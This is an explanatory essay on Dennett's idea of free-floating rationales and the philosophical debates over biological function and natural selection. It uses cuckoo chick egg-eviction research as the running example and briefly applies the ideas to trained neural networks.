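# Free-floating rationales: reasons without a reasoner in evolved and trained systems

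## What is a reason that no one has in mind?

A free-floating rationale is a reason that explains why a trait or behaviour exists, although neither the system with the trait nor whatever produced it represents that reason. The philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced the term in 1983 for clever behaviour that animals almost certainly did not think up. Philosophers and biologists still disagree about whether such reasons belong to nature or only to our descriptions of it. The disagreement now extends to artificial neural networks, whose behaviour comes from automatic adjustment during training rather than from instructions a programmer wrote.

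The cuckoo chick is a standard example. Its mother lays her egg in the nest of another species, such as a reed warbler, and leaves. The chick hatches before the warblers do, and according to Science Musings (1991) it throws their eggs out of the nest before its eyes are open. Science News Explores' *When parenting goes cuckoo* describes how the chick pushes an egg onto its back, braces its feet on the sides of the nest and rolls the egg over the edge, then starts on the next one.

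A biologist can ask two questions about this behaviour. The first is what makes the chick move, including what triggers the movement and which nerves and muscles produce it. The answer is a proximate explanation, which cites causes at work in the animal's own lifetime. The second is what the movement is for. The eggs contain rivals for the food that the foster parents bring, and a chick without rivals gets all of it. This is an ultimate explanation, which cites what the behaviour did for the chick's ancestors and so explains why cuckoos have it now. The two explanations don't compete, because a complete wiring diagram of the chick would not explain why chicks are wired that way.

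Dennett, in *Kinds of Minds* (1996), grants that the newborn cuckoo has no inkling of why it pushes the other eggs out of the nest. On Dennett's account, the behaviour still has a rationale, which has shaped it over the ages. Dennett calls this rationale "free floating" because nothing represents it, "in the fledgling, or anywhere else". "Anywhere else" needs qualifying, since Dennett and many biologists have written the rationale down. It is still free floating because the chick doesn't represent it and the process that produced the chick didn't either. A theorist who later spells it out doesn't change how it shaped the behaviour.

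### The broken wing

The term first appeared in Dennett's *Intentional systems in cognitive ethology* (1983). Ethologists, who study animal behaviour, wanted to describe what animals do without banning all talk of minds, as the behaviourists had, or committing too early to one model of how the brain handles information. Dennett proposed that they speak of beliefs and desires as an interim method. The article also defended adaptationism, the practice of explaining traits by what they are good for, against Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, who had mocked it as "Panglossian" after Voltaire's incurable optimist.

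*In Search of Dennett's Free-Floating Rationales* (Benzon, 2015) reproduces the central passages from Dennett, which discuss the distraction display. When a predator comes near the nest, many ground-nesting birds, including plovers, flutter away from the nest as if they had a broken wing. The predator follows what looks like an easy meal, and the chicks survive. This looks like deception, so Dennett asks what would have to go on in the bird if it really were a deceiver. He writes a soliloquy for the bird, a device borrowed from Richard Dawkins.

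In the soliloquy, the bird reasons that it nests low and can't protect its chicks from a predator that finds them. This predator will probably find them soon unless something distracts it. Its wish to catch and eat an adult bird could distract it, but only if it thought it had a fair chance. It would think so if it had evidence that the bird couldn't fly, and a feigned broken wing would be such evidence. To reason this way, the bird would need a view of what the predator wants and believes, and a plan for giving it a false belief.

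Dennett thinks it very unlikely that any bird does this. In a more realistic soliloquy, the bird sees a predator, feels "this tremendous urge to do that silly broken-wing dance", and then wonders why. He adds that even the wondering is probably too much to credit the bird with.

If the display is just a simple reflex, should we stop calling it deception? Dennett answers "yes and no". We should stop crediting the individual bird with the idea, but the display evolved because it fools predators, and any explanation of why birds perform it on just these occasions has to mention that. On this account, neither the bird nor its ancestors ever recognised the power of the trick. Dennett first says that "Mother Nature" did, then immediately clarifies that this means "nobody".

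Dennett draws a general procedure from this case. We first attribute a rationale to an animal's mind, then find that the animal is too simple to hold it. If the clever behaviour is no coincidence, "we pass the rationale from the individual to the evolving genotype." The procedure depends mainly on the condition that the behaviour is no coincidence. Past selection is supposed to satisfy that condition, but how it could do so is a separate question.

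The word "pass" can mislead, because it might suggest that the genes contain the soliloquy that the bird never thinks. Dennett later wrote in *Kinds of Minds* that the strategic principles are not explicitly coded anywhere and are only implicit in the way the animal's features fit together. The explanation still holds even though neither the bird nor anything else has thought it through.

People also attribute reasons to traits that aren't behaviour, and they do it without noticing. Some moths and butterflies have spots on their wings that look like eyes. People readily say that the spots deceive predators, though nobody supposes that a moth thought of putting them there. Dennett's evidence that this deceptive rationale is real is that we can use it to make predictions. We don't expect moths to have eye spots where the predators are bats and there are no birds, because a visual trick is wasted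 on a hunter that sees poorly. The prediction seems obvious, but a chemist who knew everything about wing pigments and nothing about predators could not have made it. Finding many eye-spotted moths in a region with no sharp-eyed hunters would count against it.

We can predict where eye spots should be missing, but not that they will appear wherever they would help. Dennett (1993) concedes the general point in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, a reply to two critics. Selection has no foresight and only filters the variants that happen to arise, so a useful trait never appears if the variant for it never arises. We get "only the rationales of hindsight". A free-floating rationale can therefore explain an existing trait without having guaranteed that the trait would appear.

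### "How come" and "what for"

Thirty years after the article on birds, Dennett (2014), in *The Evolution of Reasons*, returned to the word "why" and distinguished two meanings, "how come?" and "what for?". We answer "how come?" by describing the process that produced something, "without saying it is for anything" (quoted in Benzon), and "what for?" by giving its purpose. For example, a river bends at a certain place because the rock on the far bank is harder, but the bend has no purpose.

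The distinction between "how come" and "what for" differs from the one between proximate and ultimate explanation. A biologist could tell the cuckoo's whole evolutionary history as a how-come story, without mentioning purpose. Some chicks heaved eggs out of the nest and some didn't, and over the generations those that did left more descendants. Dennett claims that such a story adds up to a reason for the behavior: "Evolution by natural selection starts with how come and arrives at what for."

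Rouse, in *The Evolution of Articulated Reasons*, sets out the early steps. The lifeless world already had cycles, such as tides, seasons and thousands of repeating chemical reactions. Membranes formed around some of the chemical cycles and kept chance collisions from breaking them up. Some of these bundles were better than others at lasting and at making more of themselves. From then on, Dennett holds, there were reasons for the shape and order of their parts. Rouse accepts that living things are processes which can succeed or fail, but denies that this alone gives them reasons, so on this view Dennett is too early in calling a purpose a reason.

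Dennett knew that the term "free-floating rationales" made people nervous, and that some suspected it of implying ghostly entities. In 2014 he replied that rationales are "no more ghostly or problematic than numbers or centers of gravity". The planets had a number before anyone could count, and asteroids had centres of gravity before there were physicists to calculate them.

The comparison with centres of gravity shows that a statement can be true before anyone is around to make it, which answers the worry that a reason can't exist before a reasoner does. It doesn't show that rationales are as well defined as centres of gravity. Everyone who applies the standard procedure to the masses in an asteroid and their positions finds the same centre of gravity, but nobody has such a procedure for finding the reason behind a bird's display. Benzon accepts nearly everything Dennett says about the birds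 and the moths, and objects only to the noun "rationale", on the grounds that using it treats a pattern as a thing.

Dennett came to call the whole picture "competence without comprehension". In the 2014 text, the phrase describes natural selection, which can refine designs even though it has no mind and no reasons of its own. It also fits the products of selection. Dennett's 2017 book, *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, compares a termite colony with the strikingly similar Sagrada Familia, Antoni Gaudí's basilica in Barcelona. Gaudí planned the church in advance and directed the work, but "There is no Gaudí in the termite castle", as Dennett writes in a line quoted in *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection*.

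An early critic complained that Darwin seemed to think "Absolute Ignorance fully qualified to take the place of Absolute Wisdom". Dennett (2009) considers this an accurate summary of Darwin's theory, and sees the same reversal in Alan Turing's work on computation. "Computers" were once people, who needed to understand some mathematics to do their job. Turing saw that a machine could do the job by following mechanical steps, without understanding arithmetic at all.

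### The three stances

Dennett's talk of what a bird "wants" or a moth "does for a reason" relies on his older idea of the intentional stance. To take this stance is to predict a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The idea goes back to *Intentional Systems* (1971), which discusses systems whose behaviour people can at least sometimes explain and predict in this way. *Kinds of Minds* explains the stance by contrasting it with two others.

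Someone taking the physical stance predicts what an object will do from the laws of physics and the object's make-up. They predict, for example, that a stone, an alarm clock or a goldfish will fall when dropped. Someone taking the design stance assumes that a thing has a certain design and will work as it should. They can press a few buttons on an unfamiliar alarm clock and expect a noise in the morning without knowing the voltages inside. This is much quicker than working from the physics but a little riskier, since the clock may be faulty. The design stance also works on living things. Farmers relied on what seeds are supposed to do long before anyone knew the chemistry of growth.

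The intentional stance is quicker and riskier still. Dennett's favourite example is a chess computer. To predict its next move, we list the legal moves, rank them from best to worst, and expect it to play the best. The method works on programs with quite different internal designs. When only one move avoids disaster, the prediction is nearly certain. No law of physics or particular detail of the program singles out that move, but there are overwhelmingly good reasons for it. Dennett doesn't think that using this method requires us to settle whether the computer cares about winning.

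That tolerance is useful, but it also means that success with the intentional stance doesn't by itself establish a free-floating rationale. The stance is a method for predicting what a system will do, while a rationale is supposed to explain why the system is built that way. *The Singleton Fallacy*, a paper on language models, gives the example of people saying that a chainsaw "doesn't want to start". Nobody concludes from this that there is a rationale for its not starting. Dennett uses the stance to find a candidate rationale for the plover's behavior, by asking what a rational agent that behaved this way would be trying to do. Whether the candidate is the true rationale depends on what happened to the bird's ancestors, however well it predicts the bird's behavior.

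### Having a reason, representing it, understanding it

The claim that a plover feigns injury in order to save its chicks can mean three different things, and much of the dispute over free-floating rationales comes from switching between these meanings.

The weakest claim is that the behaviour has a reason. This claim is about history, and it can be true of things with no nervous system. Plants that are heavily grazed often evolve poisons, the grazers evolve tolerance, and the plants evolve stronger poisons or barbs. Plants have no minds, but Dennett notes that biologists can model this exchange with game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, as though both sides were making moves.

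A stronger claim is that the system represents the reason. A representation is, roughly, an inner state that stands for something and that the system uses in its place. A system therefore represents a reason when one of its inner states encodes that reason and helps to produce the behaviour. The boundary between systems that represent and systems that don't is not sharp. Dennett asks whether a lock contains a representation of its key, and says we can call the metal strip in a thermostat a representation of the room's temperature or equally well decline to. The question is more definite for the plover, which represents a reason for its display only if some state in the bird stands for the predator's being fooled, or for the chicks' being safe, and drives the display. There need not be such a state, because a long enough list of rules, each pairing a cue with an action, could produce the same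 performance. Dennett expects nature to favour such lists where they suffice, much as spy agencies tell each agent only what the job requires. The agencies do this for secrecy, whereas such lists evolve because selection tends to come across the most economical workable design first.

The strongest claim is that the system understands the reason. *Kinds of Minds* borrows a distinction from the philosopher Andy Clark and the psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith between knowledge that is *in* a system and knowledge that is available *to* it. A cuckoo chick's wiring contains a good deal of knowledge about nests and rivals, but the chick can use it only to push eggs out of the nest. Dennett says a reason is an agent's own only if the agent constructs a representation of it that the agent can then revise, apply elsewhere and endorse.

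A system can represent a rule explicitly while the reason for the rule floats free, as an imaginary robot from the same book shows. The robot pushes a trolley round a supermarket and consults a slip of paper with a line of code on it, which instructs it to buy a half gallon of milk only if that costs less than two quarts. The slip represents the rule that guides what the robot buys, but not why the rule is a good one. If the robot's engineers installed the rule, the reason may be in their heads and nowhere in the machine. Dennett then supposes that the engineers only made the robot sensitive to cost, and that it arrived at the rule through its own experience and would drop it if later experience went against it. That robot has a better claim to the reason, though it still might not be able to state it.

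Evidence about whether a behaviour has a reason comes from the history of the lineage. Evidence about whether the animal represents that reason comes from its inner workings, and evidence about whether it understands the reason comes from what it can do with that reason in new circumstances. A film of a plover's limping display, however convincing, can't settle any of these questions.

All of this carries over to trained networks, with one complication. A neural network starts out with more or less random connections, and gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the strength, or weight, of each connection slightly in the direction that lowers the error or raises the reward. The result is a policy, the rule by which the system turns inputs into actions, usually stored in the weights. In 1996 Dennett compared such networks with evolved creatures and agreed with the psychologist B. F. Skinner that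 it makes little difference where shaping by selection stops and shaping by training begins. If they are right, a policy could have a free-floating rationale just as the cuckoo's heaving does. But networks, unlike cuckoos, have designers who chose the reward for reasons of their own, so we can't assume that nobody had the rationale in mind. It is also not obvious what a network itself can do with reasons. *Against Coercion* (2026) separates merely having aims from thinking and planning explicitly in terms of reasons, and holds that current language models arguably show some of the latter. When a trained policy does something that makes sense to us, the reason we see in it may have shaped the policy during training, and the network may or may not also encode that reason. Alternatively, the behaviour may be a by-product of something else that training favoured, and the reason only the observer's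 projection.

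## How can natural selection supply a reason?

Biologists say that cuckoo chicks push eggs out of the nest because this wins them extra food, but a chick gets that food only after it has emptied the nest, so the food can't cause the pushing. The philosopher Justin Garson raises the same puzzle about zebras. Biologists say that zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies, which seems to explain the stripes by one of their effects. Bauer (2007), in *Normativity without Artifice*, describes why this makes philosophers uneasy. When a person acts for a purpose, a thought of the goal comes first and helps to cause the act. A flower that changes colour "in order to" attract pollinators has no such thought, so it looks as if the pollinators' later visit must be causing the change.

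The puzzle goes away once we distinguish a single push, which philosophers call a token, from the kind of push it is, which they call a type. This chick's push this morning is a token, and it brings food later. But chicks in earlier generations made pushes of the same type. Those pushes removed rivals, so the chicks that made them left more descendants, which inherited the genes that had made their ancestors push. The causes of this morning's push therefore include the effects of earlier pushes, and every cause comes before its effect. The past benefits of ejecting eggs explain today's behaviour, even when we state the reason in the present tense.

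### Functions

Philosophers worked out this idea while arguing about what it means for something to have a function. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. *The Strangeness of Functions* gives the example of noses, which hold up glasses but aren't for that. In 1973 Larry Wright proposed a formula to separate functions from lucky side effects. The function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Hearts are there because they pump blood, not because they make noise. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits Wright with changing the direction of the debate. But Garson (2020), in *Edmond Goblot's (1858-1935) Selected Effects Theory of Function*, points out that the French philosopher Edmond Goblot had defended a similar view early in the twentieth century.

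Wright's formula is too broad. Christopher Boorse described a scientist who notices gas leaking from a split hose and passes out from the fumes before he can mend it. The split is still there because it lets out gas, and the gas escapes because of the split, so the formula implies that the split's function is to let out gas. Wright also left the word "because" unexplained. Cummins (1975) complains in *Functional Analysis* that a sense of "because" in which hearts exist because they pump needs as much explaining as "function" does.

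Selected-effects accounts explain the "because" through a history of copying. In *In Defense of Proper Functions*, Millikan (1989) says that, roughly, an item has a "proper function" if it is a copy of earlier items that did a certain thing, and it exists partly because they did it. The split hose fails this test because it isn't a copy of earlier splits that gassed scientists. Millikan adds a clause for new products of old devices. A chameleon's skin may show a pattern no chameleon has shown before, but the pattern still has the function of matching the background because the colour-changing mechanism is for matching backgrounds. In *Functions as Selected Effects*, Neander defines a biological trait's function more simply as the effect for which natural selection selected it.

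These definitions allow a thing to have a function that it can't perform. A diseased heart is still for pumping, and a mating display that attracts nobody is still for attracting a mate. By the same reasoning, a cuckoo chick's attempt to push an egg out of the nest has a rationale even if the chick never succeeds.

They also have a consequence that many people find hard to accept. Millikan imagines that scattered molecules come together by cosmic accident to form an exact double of you. The double's heart pumps, but it has no proper function, because it is not a copy of anything. Millikan accepts this, and compares the double to fool's gold, which resembles gold enough to deceive people. On her view, to have a function is to have a certain kind of history, just as water is H2O, whatever people had in mind when they used the word before chemistry. She gives the same answer to critics who object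 that William Harvey discovered what the heart is for without knowing about natural selection. Neander thinks the theory can meet that objection without giving up conceptual analysis, because the relevant concept is the one modern biologists use.

If Cummins is right, there are no free-floating rationales. He argues that citing a function explains why something is there only if an agent put it there for that reason. He imagines a stone fragment that fell from a ruined building and stuck upright in a mosaic, where it happens to cast a shadow like the pointer of a sundial. The local people have told the time by it for centuries. Telling the time is now its function, but that doesn't explain why the stone is there, because nobody put it there for that purpose. By the same reasoning, nobody put hearts into animals, so what hearts do can't explain why animals have them.

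On Cummins's own view, a part's function is whatever it contributes to something the larger system can do. On an assembly line, each worker's function is the task we cite to explain how the line turns out its product. The heart's function is to pump because we cite its pumping to explain how blood carries food and oxygen round the body. Philosophers call this a causal-role function, and it doesn't depend on history. He notes that if flying stopped helping pigeons survive, we would still say their wings are for flying.

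Biologists often need causal-role functions. In *Function Without Purpose*, the philosopher Ron Amundson and the biologist George Lauder defend their use in evolutionary biology. An anatomist, for example, can work out how a wing produces lift without knowing anything about the bird's ancestors. But something can have a causal role without having a purpose. Millikan points out that clouds have the causal role of making rain in the water cycle, though they aren't for anything. More importantly, a free-floating rationale is supposed to explain why a part exists, and Cummins doesn't offer causal roles as explanations of that.

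The sundial example leaves open whether other things in nature could have such an explanation. The stone has no ancestors that were copied because they told the time, whereas hearts have ancestors that pumped. Cummins anticipates this reply and thinks it misunderstands evolution. On his view, an organism has a part because its inherited genetic "plan" specifies the part, and the plan changes only through mutation. Natural selection "cannot alter a plan, but it can trim the set". His evidence is the contractile vacuole, a small sac that freshwater single-celled organisms use to expel excess water. Some marine species also have one, although they face the reverse problem, and he thinks the explanation of its presence is almost certainly the same in both. A defender of selected effects could answer that the marine species may have inherited the sac from ancestors that needed it. The remark about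 trimming is harder to answer, and it started a separate dispute.

### An invented population

A small calculation with invented numbers shows what selection adds. It assumes that the birds reproduce asexually, so every chick inherits its parent's behaviour. At the start, 1% of chicks eject eggs. Ejectors leave an average of 1.10 surviving offspring each, and the others leave 1.00. Biologists call these averages the fitnesses of the two types.

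It is easiest to follow the odds, meaning the number of ejectors divided by the number of non-ejectors. The odds start at 1 to 99. In each generation the number of ejectors grows by a factor of 1.10 and the number of non-ejectors by a factor of 1.00, so the odds grow by a factor of 1.1. After *t* generations they are

odds = 1.1^*t* / 99

Ejectors make up half the population when the odds equal 1. This happens when 1.1^*t* = 99, so *t* = ln 99 / ln 1.1, or about 48 generations. Ejectors are about 9% of the population after 24 generations, 91% after 72 and 99% after 96. An explanation of why nearly all the chicks eject eggs by then has to include the fact that ejecting them raised the number of surviving offspring.

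Now suppose both fitnesses are 1.00, perhaps because the foster parents bring so much food that rivals do a chick no harm. The odds then stay the same, so in a very large population ejectors remain at 1%. In a small population their share changes by chance, which biologists call drift, and a type that starts at 1% with no advantage has a 1% chance of eventually taking over. If ejectors do take over, every chick ejects eggs with the same muscles and in response to the same cues as in the population where selection spread ejection, and the two populations would look the same on film. But here ejection has no rationale, because it did not spread by benefiting the chicks. Its causal role is unchanged, since it still clears the nest and leaves all the food to one chick.

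The rationale depends on the difference between the two fitnesses. If both types left 1.10 offspring, ejectors would leave as many as in the first case but would not spread. If the fitnesses instead became equal only after generation 96, the earlier difference would still explain how ejection became common. But some versions of the selected-effects theory count only recent selection, and on those versions ejection would eventually lose its function.

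Kingsbury argues that any degree of selection is enough to give a trait a function. That seems right as long as selection contributed to the outcome, though when the advantage is very weak, luck explains most of the outcome. With a fitness of 1.001 instead of 1.10, ejectors would need about 4,600 generations to reach half the population, and in a small population drift could easily outweigh so slight an advantage.

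This invented case is also unusually simple. Christie, Brusse and colleagues, in *Are biological traits explained by their 'selected effect' functions?*, object that selected-effects theorists have built their definitions around such simple scenarios, and that in more complex ones the definitions leave out the facts that explain the trait. Suppose that the advantage of ejecting eggs shrinks as ejectors become common and vanishes when they reach 30%. The population then settles at 30%. "Ejection wins the chick more food" is true, but it doesn't explain why only 30% of chicks eject eggs. To explain that, we need to know how the payoff depends on what the other birds do. Ejection may still have a rationale in such a population, but a one-line rationale can be true and leave out most of the explanation.

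### Selection for and selection of

Suppose that in the invented population the gene that makes chicks eject eggs also gives them slightly darker feet. Dark feet then spread from 1% to half the population in the same 48 generations. The calculation is identical for both traits, so we can't tell from the figures which one caused the spread.

Elliott Sober's 1984 book *The Nature of Selection* uses a child's toy to distinguish selection *of* from selection *for*. The toy is a closed tube divided into levels by discs with holes that get smaller towards the bottom. Inside are balls of several sizes, and all the balls of one size have the same colour. The smallest are green. When a child shakes the tube, only the green balls reach the bottom. There has been selection *of* green balls, since they got through, but selection *for* smallness only, because their size let them through. Small balls painted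 red would still fall, and a large green ball would still get stuck.

In the same way, the invented population underwent selection for ejecting eggs and selection of dark feet, which are a by-product. A free-floating rationale requires selection for a trait, and to find out whether there was any, we have to know what would have happened to chicks that had one trait without the other. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that the theory of natural selection can't support the distinction between selection for and selection of. Sober (2008) rejects his argument in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*.

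The toy has selection for smallness, but nobody would say that the balls are small in order to reach the bottom. Shaking the tube moves the balls without changing their sizes, whereas birds that survive produce more birds like themselves. Garson has proposed extending the selected-effects theory to sorting among things that don't reproduce, but Bourrat (2021) objects that the extended theory seems to give functions to things that intuitively have none.

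Bauer raises a doubt on behalf of those who think that purposes require minds, which is that a reason supplied by selection may be no more than a cause that happens to matter. The Moon's gravity explains the tides and its magnetic field doesn't, yet nobody concludes that the Moon's gravity is for making tides. Picking out the effect that mattered is therefore not enough to establish a purpose. One difference is that the past effects of ejecting eggs help explain why chicks still do it, whereas the tides don't help explain why the Moon has gravity. Veit (2021), in *Agential thinking*, reports wide agreement among philosophers of biology that selected effects make talk of purposes in nature more than a metaphor. Bauer's deeper worry is that some lineages died out and others didn't, but it isn't obvious that the survivors met a standard that the others failed to meet. A free-floating rationale,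 as defined here, doesn't require such a standard, only that a trait's past effects help explain why it persists.

### Does selection explain this chick?

Shaking the toy explains why all the balls at the bottom are green, but not why any particular ball is green. Sober thinks natural selection similarly explains why the organisms in a population have a trait, but not why any particular organism has it. *Natural Selection and Contrastive Explanation* gives an everyday parallel. If a woman chooses only blue-eyed partners, her taste explains why all her partners have had blue eyes, but not why one of them, Thom, does. Pust, in *Natural Selection Explanation and Origin Essentialism*, calls Sober's position the Negative View. The Positive View, which Neander defends, is that selection can explain why an individual organism has its traits.

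Birch (2012), in *The Negative View of Natural Selection*, sets out Sober's argument using organisms that each have a single parent. One organism has trait G, survives and leaves two offspring, which inherit G. Another has trait B and dies without offspring. Selection explains why the G parent had offspring and the B organism had none. If selection had favoured B, either the G parent would have died childless and its offspring would never have existed, or they would have been born anyway and inherited G. They wouldn't have had B in either case. Sober concludes that selection doesn't explain why each of them has G rather than B.

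This argument depends on the words "rather than". In Sober's analogy, a man's sweet tooth explains why he orders dessert, but not why he orders cake rather than ice cream. Helgeson (2015) states the resulting position in *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions in the Debate over Selection*. Selection may explain why the nest contains a chick that ejects eggs rather than another chick that doesn't. But according to Sober, it can't explain why this particular chick ejects eggs rather than leaving them alone.

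Neander replies that selection does more than sort finished types, because it works cumulatively. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ejecting eggs takes two mutations, and that in each generation one in a million carriers of the first acquires the second. While only 100 birds carry the first mutation, we would expect to wait about 10,000 generations for a bird with both. If the first mutation is useful by itself and selection spreads it to a million birds, we would expect to wait about one generation. Selection has then made the complete behaviour far more likely to appear. This is a good answer to the idea that selection is merely a sieve, but it doesn't refute Sober. As Birch notes, someone who holds the Negative View can accept that selection explains why an adaptation arises in a population, and still deny that it explains why one particular bird has it.

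Birch therefore attacks the test on which the argument relies. According to this test, a cause explains why one thing happened rather than another only if the other thing would have happened had the cause been different. Suppose you are stuck in London rather than in Paris because there are leaves on the line and the drivers are on strike. Clearing the leaves alone wouldn't have got you to Paris, and neither would ending the strike alone. By the test, neither the leaves nor the strike explains why you are still in London, which is absurd. Birch finds the same fault in a biological case. Suppose pale moths never survive to breed. If a dark moth's parents had been pale, it wouldn't have been pale, because it wouldn't have existed, so by the test its parents' genes don't explain why it is dark rather than pale.

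Birch prefers a method from the philosopher Michael Strevens, in which we construct the most plausible story where the other outcome happens and then see which actual events we had to change. Birch argues that past selection can be among those events. Helgeson replies that the story has to be about the same individual, and that Birch hasn't said what would make it the same. We know who we mean when we say "if I had trained harder", because the imagined runner shares most of a life with the real one, but a bird at the end of a different evolutionary history shares no part of its life with any real bird. Helgeson argues that both sides need a theory of what makes an individual the same individual, and that defenders of the Positive View haven't supplied one.

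Cheng, in *Organismic Traits and the Explanatory Scope of Natural Selection*, thinks that the two sides are mostly answering different but legitimate questions, and that the Negative View still fails as a claim about all organisms. One of Cheng's exceptions is gene transfer between organisms that aren't parent and offspring. A bacterium can pick up a gene for drug resistance from a neighbour, and the gene may be common among its neighbours because of selection. Selection then helps explain why this bacterium is resistant when it might not have been. Its identity isn't in doubt, because it was alive before it got the gene. (Gradient descent likewise changes a network that already exists.) Cuckoos get their genes from their parents, so this exception doesn't settle the question for them.

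The claim that this chick ejects eggs "because" ejection benefits it can be true if it means that cuckoo chicks generally eject eggs because doing so helped their ancestors leave descendants. Sober and Neander could both accept that. The food the chick has yet to receive does not cause the push, so the claim is false if read that way. Sober and Neander disagree only about whether the ancestral history also explains why this particular chick ejects eggs rather than leaving them alone. If Sober is right, this chick does so just because it inherited the relevant genes and developed normally.

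Dennett's idea holds either way, because it attaches the rationale to the lineage and not to the individual bird. But if Sober is right, we shouldn't describe the rationale as another cause acting in this chick, alongside its genes and nerves. This chick's push has a rationale only because it belongs to a type of behaviour that spread for that reason.

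## Why does a cuckoo chick throw out eggs?

The usual answer is that the chick gets more food. Charles Darwin gave this answer in 1859, in a passage that Gloag, Tuero and colleagues quote in *The economics of nestmate killing in avian brood parasites*. Ornithologists have since tested the idea by changing what is in the nest.

Eighteenth-century naturalists knew that the hosts' own young disappeared from nests with a cuckoo in them, but not how. Some blamed the mother cuckoo, and others thought the cuckoo chick smothered its smaller nestmates. Edward Jenner rejected both ideas in *Observations on the Natural History of the Cuckoo* (1788). Adult cuckoos left Gloucestershire in the first week of July, but host chicks still disappeared from nests where cuckoos hatched later. And a cuckoo's egg is not much larger than a hedge sparrow's, so the hatchlings start out about the same size.

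Jenner next suspected the foster parents. Then, in June 1787, he found a nest he could observe easily, at the edge of a hedge, and watched a newly hatched cuckoo push a young hedge sparrow over the side. When he put in an egg, the chick threw that out too. He also noticed that a young cuckoo has an unusually broad back with a hollow in the middle, which holds the egg or nestling while the chick climbs. The hollow fills in by about the twelfth day, and Jenner found that the urge to evict ends at about the same time.

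Anderson, Moskát and colleagues (2009) report in *Egg Eviction Imposes a Recoverable Cost of Virulence in Chicks* that cuckoos in the nests of great reed warblers start evicting about two days after hatching. The urge typically disappears by day five, though it lasts longer with some other hosts. Touching something in the nest seems to trigger it. The chick is blind, and Jenner saw it feel eggs and nestlings with its wingtips before it began. If he gave it a bird too heavy to lift, it stayed "restless and uneasy". Honza, Vošlajerová and Moskát (2007), who filmed evictions for *Eviction behaviour of the common cuckoo Cuculus canorus chicks*, found that a chick's weight affected when it began but that temperature made no difference. Chicks evicted by day and by night, whether or not a foster parent was at the nest.

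"It evicts to get more food" combines several claims, any of which could be false even if the others were true. Nestmates must take more food from the cuckoo than they attract for it. Evicting them must harm the cuckoo less than living with them would. There must also be a reason why the chick does this while blind and newly hatched, rather than its much stronger mother doing it or the chick waiting until it is stronger.

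### Is company costly?

Comparing cuckoos that failed to clear the nest with cuckoos that succeeded can mislead, because a chick that failed may have been weak to begin with or may have worn itself out trying. Grim, Rutila and colleagues (2009), in *Experimentally Constrained Virulence is Costly for Common Cuckoo Chicks*, avoided this problem in an experiment on cuckoos in the nests of redstarts, small songbirds that nest in cavities. They removed the redstart eggs as soon as the cuckoo hatched, so that no cuckoo had anything to evict. Five days later, when the urge to evict had passed, they put redstart chicks in with some of the cuckoos.

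The cuckoos that shared a nest got less food than those alone in the nest, grew more slowly and were less likely to fledge (leave the nest alive). Those that fledged did so later and weighed less. Neither group had evicted anything, so the effort of eviction can't explain the difference. Redstart nests often have steep sides that prevent eviction, and Grim and colleagues conclude that cuckoos share these nests only as a by-product of the nest's design.

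Cuckoo chicks that end up sharing a nest naturally seem to do better than this. Samaš, Rutila and Grim (2016), in *The common redstart as a suitable model to study cuckoo-host coevolution*, followed 81 cuckoo chicks in Finnish nest boxes. Sixteen failed to evict all the redstarts, and 12 of those 16 (75%) fledged, compared with 55 of the 65 (85%) that had the nest to themselves. The difference was not statistically significant, but it was in the direction expected from the experiment, and sixteen chicks are too few to distinguish a loss of ten percentage points from no loss.

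Samaš and colleagues warn that sharing a nest might do harm that shows up only later. The British Ornithologists' Union (BOU) summarises later fieldwork, which found that cuckoos from shared nests were lighter when they left and began to fly at an older age, but caught up in weight afterwards. They may catch up because one redstart parent follows its own young, which leave almost a week earlier, while the other looks after only the cuckoo.

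The experiment is better evidence than the natural nests that sharing a nest harms a cuckoo, because the researchers decided which cuckoos shared. In the natural nests, feeble chicks may have been more likely to fail to throw out the eggs, which would make sharing look worse than it is. Chicks facing a large clutch may also have been more likely to fail, and if birds that lay large clutches are good providers, that would make sharing look better than it is. The natural nests are a better guide to how much sharing ordinarily harms a cuckoo in a redstart nest, which may be not very much.

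### Is eviction cheaper?

Throwing out eggs is hard work for a hatchling. In a companion experiment, also with redstarts, Grim, Rutila and colleagues (2009), in *The cost of virulence*, found that chicks spared the work grew about 20 to 30% better during the eviction period. The more effort a chick put into evicting, the less often its foster parents fed it, and evicting chicks often seemed to ignore an adult offering food. If the point of eviction is food, the chick gives up some now to get more later. The evictors eventually reached about the same weight as the others but fledged at an older age.

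Anderson and colleagues mention that the redstart experiments included putting evicted eggs back in the nest, which would have made some chicks work harder than they do in nature. They avoided this in their own experiment in Hungary with great reed warblers, whose nests are open. When the cuckoo hatched, they randomly assigned each nest to one of two groups, leaving the host eggs for the chick to evict in 21 nests and removing them from the other 17.

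Evictors and non-evictors weighed about the same up to day two. Non-evictors were then heavier by an average of 2.4 g over days three to five, and by 4.8 g over days six to eight. On the growth curve that Anderson and colleagues fitted, a typical evictor weighed about 16 g on day four and 35 g on day seven, so non-evictors were roughly 15% heavier. From day nine the difference was no longer significant. At the last weighing before fledging, evictors averaged 84.8 g and non-evictors 85.6 g. The two groups also did not differ significantly in the age at which they fledged.

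By then each group had only seven chicks left to weigh, so a lasting difference of a few grams could have gone unnoticed. Anderson and colleagues also looked at whether eggs lying under a nest attract predators. Predators took 8 of 15 evictor nests and 3 of 14 non-evictor nests. The difference was not significant, and with so few nests, chance alone could easily produce it. If it were real, though, it would matter far more to a cuckoo than a few grams in its first week.

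Among the evictors, the chicks that threw out five eggs were the heaviest, by 7.5 g over those that threw out four and by 9.4 g over those that threw out two, which seems to contradict the other findings. Anderson and colleagues suggest that these chicks had better foster parents, either because birds able to lay more eggs are also better at feeding chicks or because cuckoos remove fewer eggs when they lay in the nests of good parents. Nobody assigned the number of eggs at random, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the work from the quality of the foster parents, although the comparison between evictors and non-evictors can.

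None of these experiments directly compared the harm to a cuckoo chick from evicting eggs with the harm from sharing the nest, but the two redstart experiments allow an indirect comparison. Chicks that evicted eggs caught up in weight, whereas chicks that had to share were less likely to fledge. Grim and colleagues propose that selection favours eviction because it harms the cuckoo chick much less than living with host chicks does. The evidence supports this for redstart nests, though the size of the benefit is somewhat uncertain because cuckoos that naturally share a nest do fairly well.

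### Parasites that gain from company

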